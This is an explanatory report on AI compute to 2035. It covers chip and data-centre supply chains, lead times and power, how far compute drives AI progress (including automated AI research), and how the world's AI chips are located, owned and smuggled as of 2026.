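# Chip, Data-Centre and Energy Decisions and the Course of AI to 2035

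## What are compute decisions, and why must they be made years ahead?

Compute is the computing capacity that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and also the work it does. It depends on a long chain of physical things, from chip factories to power plants. A compute decision is any choice to build, buy, block or redirect part of that chain. Amazon makes one when it orders chips for a new site. So does a grid operator when it moves one data centre ahead of another in the connection queue, or a government when it bans a chip's sale abroad.

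Five technology companies now spend more on capital projects, mostly data centres, than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Most of that money buys chips and servers that their owners will replace within about six years, but data centres also depend on transformers and power lines that should still be working in 2060.

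### From chip design to power plant

An AI chip is a processor designed for the huge numbers of simultaneous calculations that AI needs. Nvidia's are the best known, and the industry calls them GPUs (graphics processing units), after the graphics chips they descend from. Google has TPUs, and Huawei has the Ascend series. Most of these companies design their chips but don't manufacture them. They send the designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose fabrication plants, or fabs, make nearly all the world's leading AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

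The most advanced fabs depend on EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to pattern silicon with features smaller than a virus. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines. The fabs use them to make logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Each die can measure at most about 850 square millimetres. A logic die needs a fast supply of data to be useful, and it gets this from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of memory dies beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most HBM.

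Advanced packaging joins these parts into one working chip. The logic dies and the HBM sit on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon, whose dense copper wiring carries far more data than an ordinary circuit board's. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. Output of finished chips grows only as fast as the supply of the slowest-growing input, which in late 2025 was probably HBM.

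Chips go into servers, which go into racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to chillers outside. The data centre is the building that houses the racks, along with its cooling plant, backup diesel generators and a substation, where transformers step the grid's high voltage down to a level the site can use.

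A data centre usually also depends on a transmission line and a power plant outside the site. The largest sites now reach one gigawatt (GW), the output of a typical nuclear plant. Some developers generate their own electricity on site, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, started on its own gas turbines, with a grid connection to follow.

### Training, inference and three units

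Training is the computation that produces an AI model, and it takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a model in use produces answers continually. In modelling for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the consultancy McKinsey expects inference to rise from 16% of British compute demand in 2023 to between 57% and 71% in 2035 (DSIT, 2025).

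DSIT also says that chat and voice applications need domestic data centres because they need fast responses, but this looks overstated, at least for text. Epoch AI calculates that a signal travels from Texas to New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. The case for domestic data centres is stronger for self-driving cars and for medical data that must by law stay in the country.

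Three units recur in discussions of compute. The first is FLOP per second (FLOP/s), the number of floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications, that a chip performs each second. The total work in a training run is measured in FLOP, without the "per second". The second is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses any chip's rated speed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* computes it from the rated speed for 8-bit operations, which are low-precision but good enough for most AI work. One H100 is rated at 1.979 × 10^15 of these per second. Nvidia advertises twice that figure, for a mode that skips zeros, but most workloads cannot use this mode. The third unit is the gigawatt of IT load, the electrical power that a data centre's computing equipment alone draws, excluding cooling.

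To convert between them, take one gigawatt of IT load and fill it with H100s. The chip alone draws up to 700 watts. But it sits in a server with other processors, memory and network cards, and NVIDIA (2022) lists about 10.2 kilowatts as the maximum for a server with eight H100s, or 1,275 watts per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14% for the rest of the computing equipment in the hall. So:

- 1,275 W × 1.14 ≈ 1,454 W of IT load per chip
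- 1,000,000,000 W ÷ 1,454 W ≈ 690,000 chips, which is 690,000 H100e
- 690,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s

Training xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. This cluster would perform that many in a little over four days at its full rated speed. A real run would take longer because chips are idle much of the time while data is moved to them.

DSIT uses a simpler rule of thumb that one gigawatt runs about a million high-end GPUs. The rule assumes that each GPU draws 1,000 watts and that nothing else needs power, so it is useful for a first check of an announcement but overestimates the number of GPUs. Epoch AI generally allows 1.74 watts of IT load for each watt of chip power. At that rate, a gigawatt can run only about 575,000 chips of 1,000 watts each.

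The rule also changes with every chip generation. NVIDIA fits 40,000 of its newest GPUs, the Rubin, into a 100-megawatt site, which makes 400,000 per gigawatt. That is far fewer chips than with H100s, because each Rubin draws more power. But each is rated at 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, nearly nine times as much as an H100, so a gigawatt holds about 3.5 million H100e, five times as many as with H100s. NVIDIA does not specify whether its 100 megawatts include cooling. If they do, the figure per gigawatt of IT load is higher. Forecasts for the same set of data centres can therefore show very different growth rates depending on whether they are in gigawatts or H100e.

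A site needs a larger power connection than its IT load. Epoch AI assumes that peak power is 1.2 times the IT load for hyperscalers (the few companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that own very large cloud data centres) and 1.4 times for everyone else. A "one-gigawatt data centre" may therefore contain only 0.7 or 0.8 GW of computing equipment. H100e measures only rated speed. Memory, networking and software determine how much of that speed a user gets, and they matter most for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated compute grew 2.6-fold.

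### How long each asset takes and how long it lasts

The usual measure of delay for data centres is time to power, the time from a project's approval to its first running chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts it at 22 to 42 months across ten countries. That range excludes site selection and early permitting. After its first chips are running, a 100-megawatt site needs about another year to reach full load.

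Waiting times for large transformers are harder to establish. A 2025 survey by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reported in POWER magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants. For high-capacity units, pv magazine (2026) and the IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) both give waits of up to four years. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the IEA's 2026 work, gives two to three years for transformers, five for gas turbines and one to two for high-end memory. Patrick Tarver, a transformer dealer quoted in POWER's article, denies that there is a shortage at all. He offers delivery 12 to 14 months after the drawings are approved, and blames longer waits on utilities' closed lists of approved suppliers. Tarver has a commercial interest in this claim, and POWER could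 not confirm how widely his account holds. But if he is even partly right, some buyers could shorten their wait even if no new factories were built.

A transformer has a design life of 35 to 40 years, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times*.

Single projects best show how long fabs and nuclear plants take to build. TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Vogtle 3, a reactor in the US state of Georgia, went from first concrete in 2013 to commercial service in 2023. Chinese builders take around six years to build a reactor. In the table, "planning convention" marks rounded values that engineers commonly assume.

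| Asset | Lead time | Useful life | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | 1–2 years for high-end memory | 3–6 years | *The IEA Weighs in*; Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Data-centre building, with power and cooling | 2–3.5 years to first running chips | about 15 years | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Chip fab | 3–4 years | decades for the building, less for the tools | TSMC Arizona; planning convention |
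| Large transformer | 2–3 years, up to 4 or 5 for some units | 35–40 years | POWER magazine; Phillips-Robins and colleagues; Wood Mackenzie |
| Transmission line | 4–8 years in rich countries | 40 years or more | planning convention |
| Gas plant | about 5 years for the turbine alone | 25–40 years | *The IEA Weighs in*; planning convention |
| Nuclear plant | 6–10 years of construction, after licensing | 40–60 years or more | Vogtle 3 and Chinese projects; planning convention |

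The lifetimes of chips, servers and buildings are less fixed than they look. Owners keep chips and servers for three to six years before replacing them. Chips drop out of frontier training sooner. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, after which older chips move to inference and less demanding work. The fifteen-year life of a building is a modelling assumption, and its cooling and floors may become inadequate for new racks before then. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* expects a further fourfold rise by 2027.

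Planning is difficult because the assets in the table that take longest to build outlast many generations of the chips they serve. A transformer that a utility orders in early 2027 arrives in 2029 or 2030 and works into the 2060s. In that time, the data centre it supplies would go through six to thirteen sets of servers. A reactor that breaks ground in 2027 and takes as long to build as Vogtle 3 would start up in 2037 and power chips that nobody has designed yet.

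No one knows how much power those chips will need for a given amount of work, either. Epoch AI estimates that leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If efficiency improves by 30% a year from 2026 to 2035, a gigawatt in 2035 will do about 11 times the work of a gigawatt today. At 50% a year, it will do 38 times the work. Demand for compute is also uncertain, but even a planner who predicted it perfectly could misjudge the power needed by a factor of more than three.

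Most data-centre spending can be revised every few years because it goes to equipment that is regularly replaced. In Epoch AI's cost model, one gigawatt of IT load costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networks and $12 billion to the building, land and utility works. If servers are replaced every four years, a building that lasts fifteen years needs four sets. The cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat, so four sets would cost about $104 billion at today's prices. The location is much harder to change, because the substation and power line stay where they are.

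Developers can sometimes beat these timetables. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days after being told it would take two years. It used an empty factory in Memphis and brought in gas turbines, which avoided the wait for a new building and grid power. These delays still limit the industry as a whole. Data centres' electricity demand grew by almost 20% in 2025, but the IEA kept its central outlook to 2030 close to the previous year's because energy and chip supply chains could not deliver much more in that time.

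### Who decides what

Companies make most of the decisions about the fast links. They design and buy the chips, choose the sites and provide the money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put spending by the largest American technology firms at some $670 billion in 2026. Governments are minor customers. In McKinsey's middle projection for Britain, the public sector accounts for 0.3 GW of the 7.2 GW of AI demand in 2035. When a government does buy or rent capacity, it usually wants sovereign compute, meaning capacity it can rely on because of its location, ownership or control.

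Grid operators plan transmission lines and decide who connects to the grid and when. Regulators decide whether a grid company may charge customers for a line before demand for it exists.

Governments have the most influence over the slow steps in expanding compute. They write the permitting rules, and the IEA found that permitting is the main cause of delay in transmission projects. They can also reform connection queues or let a data centre connect early if it agrees to cut its load at peak hours. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt US data centre and found that a one-year delay costs it about $543 million over its life, compared with $441 million for a doubling of electricity prices and $338 million for the loss of state tax incentives. They acknowledge that these figures depend on many contestable assumptions, but the ranking suggests that a faster permit is worth more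 to most developers than a subsidy, and it costs the treasury less.

Tariffs raise the price of servers, and export controls can block access to them altogether. Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, memory or chipmaking tools to named countries or firms. The United States has applied them broadly to advanced AI chips for China since October 2022. Some governments also set extra requirements for any model whose training exceeds a set number of FLOP.

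Compute decisions also depend on the manufacturers of turbines and transformers, which are adding capacity cautiously, mostly inside existing plants, because a new factory pays off only if orders last. The IEA advises governments to publish credible long-term grid plans and let buyers sign long-term supply agreements, so that manufacturers know what orders to expect before they commit to a factory.

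## How far does compute determine the pace of AI progress?

Companies that buy chips or power lines for AI expect more compute to produce more capable AI. Developers can use it to train larger models, to run more experiments in search of better methods, or to use more inference on each task and serve more users. Researchers have a decent estimate of the gain from doubling the compute used for training, but nobody has one for experiments.

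### Larger training runs

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls in a regular way as compute rises, and in 2022 a DeepMind team corrected their advice on how to split the compute between a bigger model and more data. These scaling laws are history by the standards of AI, but developers still plan training runs with them. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the relation as a power law, which becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic:

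L = k × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute in FLOP, and k and α are constants that a developer estimates from smaller runs.

For a worked doubling, take recent figures from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives a loss on unseen code of 0.246 with 10^21 FLOP and 0.222 with 10^22:

- α = log(0.246 ÷ 0.222) ÷ log(10) ≈ 0.045
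- 2^(−0.045) ≈ 0.97
- 0.222 × 0.97 ≈ 0.215

Doubling the compute from 10^22 FLOP cuts the loss by about 3%. Returns shrink as compute grows. A tenfold increase in compute between Magic's two largest runs, from roughly 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, cut the loss by 4%, compared with 10% between the two smallest. Researchers often add a constant to the formula to account for this, because no model can fully predict what people write.

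Three percent may matter more than it sounds, because small falls in loss have gone with large gains in ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's own models. According to a summary of the post (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026), GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76, only 16% lower, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

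The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, gives a better idea of how much a doubling of training compute improves models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate from 2025 studies that the score rises 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold increase in training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a doubling of training compute is equivalent to about four months of progress.

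### More inference per task and per user

In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering and so use more computing power on each question. Models without this ability had been gaining only 6 ECI points a year.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively. At 6.5 points per 2.72-fold increase in training compute, OpenAI would have needed about 30 times as much compute to gain those 22 points from pretraining alone. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This also takes compute, because the model has to generate the attempts.

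It is hard to say how much of the speed-up came from inference because, as Epoch AI points out, longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more inference all arrived within a few months of each other. One of its four measures, based on a test that allows five attempts at working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

Compute has a simpler effect on how many users a model can serve, since twice the chips can handle about twice the requests. Serving more users does not make the model more capable, but the revenue helps pay for the next chips.

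### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, including what they rented.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
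| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, while its power capacity grew a little under tenfold, from 0.2 to 1.9 GW. Better chips account for the difference.

In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and development (R&D) and inference for customers, while in 2024 R&D had the larger share. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the 2024 R&D compute went into the final training runs of released models and 90% into experiments. If that ratio still held in 2025, final training runs took about 5% of OpenAI's compute, experiments 45% and inference for customers 50%. Chinese developers seem to divide their R&D compute similarly.

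AI systems that do research also need compute for inference. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues still think that inference takes a small share of R&D spending compared with salaries and experiments, though no developer publishes this share.

### The case that compute is decisive

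Capability has risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude. This trend came into doubt when headlines declared scaling dead in late 2024 and OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointed in February 2025 (Transformer, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*). OpenAI's loss figures have since shown that pretraining has not plateaued, as Raschka (2026) concludes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

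Another reason to think compute is decisive is that better methods also depend on it. Developers find these methods by experiment, and many help much only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each word. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. A country without large clusters could read about such a method and gain almost nothing from it. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), as reported by Cunningham and colleagues, estimated that efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

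Developers act as if compute determines the pace of AI progress. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. This is evidence that OpenAI believes compute matters that much, but OpenAI could be wrong.

### The case that it is not

Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, has risen fast. The compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates for the whole training process, including the steps after pretraining, range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. A 2024 estimate puts pretraining alone at threefold a year. At threefold a year, a developer with half the compute could match today's best training run in about eight months, or in less than four at tenfold. Both figures assume that the developer learns of new methods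 as they appear.

Some of these gains need few extra chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data raised training efficiency 12-fold, and better model design raised it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, so the balance could differ at the frontier. Magic, an AI vendor, says it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese system, with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. These are the vendor's own figures and cover only pretraining.

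China is the most important test of how far compute determines progress. US export controls leave Chinese developers with far less hardware than American ones, yet they make most of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI finding from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. A four-month gap corresponds to about one doubling of training compute, so if compute were all that mattered, a developer with an eighth of the leader's training compute would trail by about a year.

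Distillation probably explains part of this. A developer that trains its model on a stronger model's outputs gets some of the benefit of the leader's compute without paying for it. The method is much better for catching up than for overtaking, and it works only while the leader offers its best model to outsiders. The four-month gap is also only between released models, and OpenAI has an unreleased model with a lower loss than any it sells.

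Most of this evidence is about reaching a level that someone else reached first. A follower can do that with much less compute, but this doesn't show that anyone could have got there first with so little.

### Why did OpenAI's loss suddenly fall faster?

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, compares the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on the same unseen code from OpenAI's codebase. In a fitted line with one bend, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This is surprising because a power law predicts that the yearly fall should shrink when compute grows steadily.

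A crude conversion assumes that OpenAI's loss responds to compute as Magic's does. On that assumption, the improvement in the slow years was equivalent to less than a twofold gain in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) each year, and the improvement in the fast period was equivalent to about a 70-fold gain each year. OpenAI's actual compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so the early improvement looks too slow for the hardware and the later improvement looks too fast.

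That pattern fits the explanation given by the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and its spare compute at once. If so, the hardware was necessary but did little for pretraining until the methods worked, and the present speed will not last. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but grants that the test set is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text.

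Loss is falling faster, but AI progress has not become seven times as fast, and the ECI shows no matching break. To explain this gap, METR researchers hypothesised in December 2026 that models differ in how well they use a longer output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning altogether, a limit that Kaplan stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which publishes Anthropic's own curve. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a sense of how much this omits, estimating that reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improve about half as fast as the open-weight frontier.

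### Would automated research run short of compute?

AI systems are taking over a growing part of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI did largely on its own, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. A developer can copy these systems far faster than anyone can build chips, so research labour might grow 100-fold while the compute for experiments hardly grows.

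What happens then depends on how well labour can stand in for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that labour and compute contribute equally today, and that labour alone then grows 100-fold. In the standard model, total research effort would grow:

- 30-fold if σ = 2, because clever researchers can replace many experiments
- tenfold if σ = 1
- not quite twofold if σ = 0.5, and no amount of extra labour could push it past two

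*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on four developers between 2014 and 2024. In the baseline model, the estimate is above 1, which means that labour and compute are substitutes. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier models, it is below 1, which means that they are complements. The result therefore depends on whether a useful experiment has to grow along with frontier models.

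Those who expect a bottleneck can point to OpenAI's 90% figure and to methods that prove useful only at scale. Chan and colleagues accept that if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an "intelligence explosion" (years of progress within months). But they note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, and that a larger research workforce might learn to extrapolate better.

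The most optimistic estimates use r, the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs. If r is above 1 once AI does all the research, progress accelerates even on fixed hardware. Ho and Whitfill put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that values like these would make progress ten times as fast within about 18 months if no other bottleneck appears.

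Scale-dependent methods weaken this estimate because past efficiency gains came while training runs were growing. Davidson thinks the correction is small. In his invented example, a yearly gain of about 3.3-fold shrinks to 2.5-fold when compute is held fixed. But that would lower r by about a quarter, reducing the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's range from 1.2 to 0.9 and the top to about 1.4.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress cannot yet sustain its own acceleration. They assume a return to research of 1, so one extra unit of research effort yields the 6.5 ECI points described above. Each ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They put the current figure at 9% and rising. The conclusion is fragile because a return of 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, would lower the threshold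 to 8%, which AI would already have passed.

Evidence from inside the companies is just as hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did up to October 2025, mostly because AI helps with the research. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a more mundane explanation in a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The pace of improvement in OpenAI's models doubled similarly in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much, so Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

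### What would twice the compute buy a country?

The most certain benefit of more compute is greater capacity for inference. A country with twice the compute can serve about twice as many users or run about twice as many AI agents, if it has access to good models.

Doubling the compute used in training is estimated to give a lead of 4.5 ECI points, or about four months. If a rival's compute grows at the same rate, the lead stays at four months rather than growing. The lead also requires one developer to control the extra hardware. If a country spreads its chips over dozens of companies and cloud customers, none of them can train a model with twice the compute.

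The gain from more experiments has not been measured, but it can be roughly estimated. According to a 2024 estimate, about a third of the cost of developing models has gone on researchers' salaries. If compute for experiments makes up the other two thirds of research effort, and σ is 1, doubling that compute raises research effort by about 60%. With a return to research of 1, this would eventually add 3 ECI points, or between two and three months of progress. The gain would be smaller where human researchers are the scarce input. If AI did the research and compute were the only scarce input, doubling compute could nearly double research effort.

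The value of a lead also depends on the pace of progress. At ten times today's pace, a country's four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the present rate.

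## Who holds the world's AI compute in 2026?

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and belongs to a few American companies. China is a distant second, but figures for its share range from 5% to 22%, partly because analysts measure different things. A chip has a location, an owner, a user and at least one government whose law can cut off the supply, and these can all be in different countries.

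One data centre in Norway has more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips that serve ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. The operator, Nscale, is British, and its formal customer is Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore that brought in 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The chips count as Norwegian by location, Chinese by use and, if Nscale owns them, British by ownership. US export law also covers them because Nvidia designed them.

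### Where the chips are

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The estimate comes mainly from customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so tracking shipments from there covers most of the world's supply. Epoch AI adds China's own production separately.

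The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, as 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

Estimating such shares from customs records takes a lot of interpretation, because the records sort goods into broad product codes and have no category for AI chips. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* adds up three codes for servers, GPUs and related parts, which include many goods unrelated to AI and miss some that matter. From January to July 2025, the United States took 40% of world imports under these codes, and China and Hong Kong took 25%. If these were shares of AI compute, the United States would have less than twice as much as China, whereas Epoch AI estimates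 that it has seven times as much.

Taiwan and the United States also seem to classify the same equipment under different customs codes. In those seven months, Taiwan recorded $32.7 billion of exports to the United States under one of the codes, while the United States recorded only $8.8 billion of imports under it. Across all three codes, however, the totals were $61.5 billion and $59.4 billion, less than 4% apart. The total is therefore far more reliable than the figure for any single code.

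Another method is to add up the capacity of known AI clusters. The Federal Reserve's figures for July 2025, which draw on an older Epoch AI dataset, imply shares of 69% for the United States, 18% for China and 4% for the European Union. That sample covers only 10–20% of world capacity, so a few newly found clusters can change the shares substantially. China's recorded total doubled in March 2024 alone, so the customs-based estimate is the better guide to location.

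### Who owns them

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns AI chips by converting the reported revenue of companies such as Nvidia and AMD into numbers of chips, then dividing the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn values for the inputs. The median result is the estimate, and the range that contains 90% of the results is the interval.

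Epoch AI found that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

The 71% is the share of compute that five companies own, wherever their data centres are, while the 72% is the share located in one territory, whoever owns the chips. The two figures are close by coincidence, so neither confirms the other. All American companies together own more than 71%, since xAI and smaller cloud companies also have large holdings.

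China's two figures differ mainly because the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Customs data can include some of these, because Chinese customs may record a server's arrival even if the exporting country has no record of sending it. The figures also cover different periods, as the customs data run into 2026.

### Shares in gigawatts

China's share looks larger in gigawatts than in H100e because its chips use more power for the same work. An extreme example is the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with earlier export controls. It draws up to 400 watts, compared with 700 for an H100, but has only 15% of the H100's rated speed, so it needs nearly four times as much power per H100e. Suppose that Chinese companies' chips need 2.3 times as much on average as everyone else's. A 5% share of the world's H100e is then an 11% share of its gigawatts:

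(5 × 2.3) ÷ (5 × 2.3 + 95) ≈ 0.11

China's share is higher still in figures for all data centres, including those that do no AI work. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates American capacity at 56 GW at the end of 2026 and Chinese capacity at more than 24 GW, or about 50% and 22% of the world total. Its Chinese figure is built up from more than 1,000 facilities, because earlier published estimates differed by a factor of 15. But data-centre capacity is a poor measure of AI compute, because many Chinese data centres have empty space and export controls limit the supply of chips to fill it.

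### How many chips have smugglers brought into China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted from a legitimate supply chain and then sold in China, so Epoch AI estimated the trade from both diversions and sales.

On the export side, indictments and press investigations allege that about 280,000 H100e went missing or were on their way to China. Two cases account for nearly 90% of this. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly has tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it imported, a gap of about 111,000 H100e. Epoch AI discounts the allegations because some may be false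 and some chips may never have reached China, then scales up the rest to cover undetected smuggling, which gives an estimate of about 530,000 H100e. It assumes that about 25% of smuggling has been detected but allows for anything from 10% to 80%, and that range alone changes the estimate eightfold.

Journalists have found dozens of dealers in China who openly sell banned chips, which is legal there. Epoch AI multiplies a plausible number of dealers by a plausible volume for each, usually between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives an estimate of about 700,000 H100e.

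These two results are close but not fully independent, because they use some of the same cases. Epoch AI combines them by averaging the simulated results, which narrows the interval. The dealer-based estimate alone runs up to 2.3 million H100e, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 H100e, but this is weak confirmation because it builds on a model from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that Epoch AI's dealer-based estimate also borrows from.

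Trade records provide separate evidence of possible chip smuggling to China. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, since Taiwanese and American records of ordinary trade differ almost fourfold for one customs code.

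Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which Chinese companies had made or legally bought about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips are already in the world total, under other owners, so only China's part changes:

- without smuggled chips: 1.2 ÷ 22 ≈ 5.5%
- with the low estimate: 1.49 ÷ 22 ≈ 7%
- with the median: 1.86 ÷ 22 ≈ 8.5%
- with the high estimate: 2.8 ÷ 22 ≈ 13%

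The median is most of the way to the customs-based estimate of 10%, so smuggling could explain most of the gap between the two methods.

### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 13% of the world stock. They owned almost none of this compute because they rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore treats use separately from ownership.

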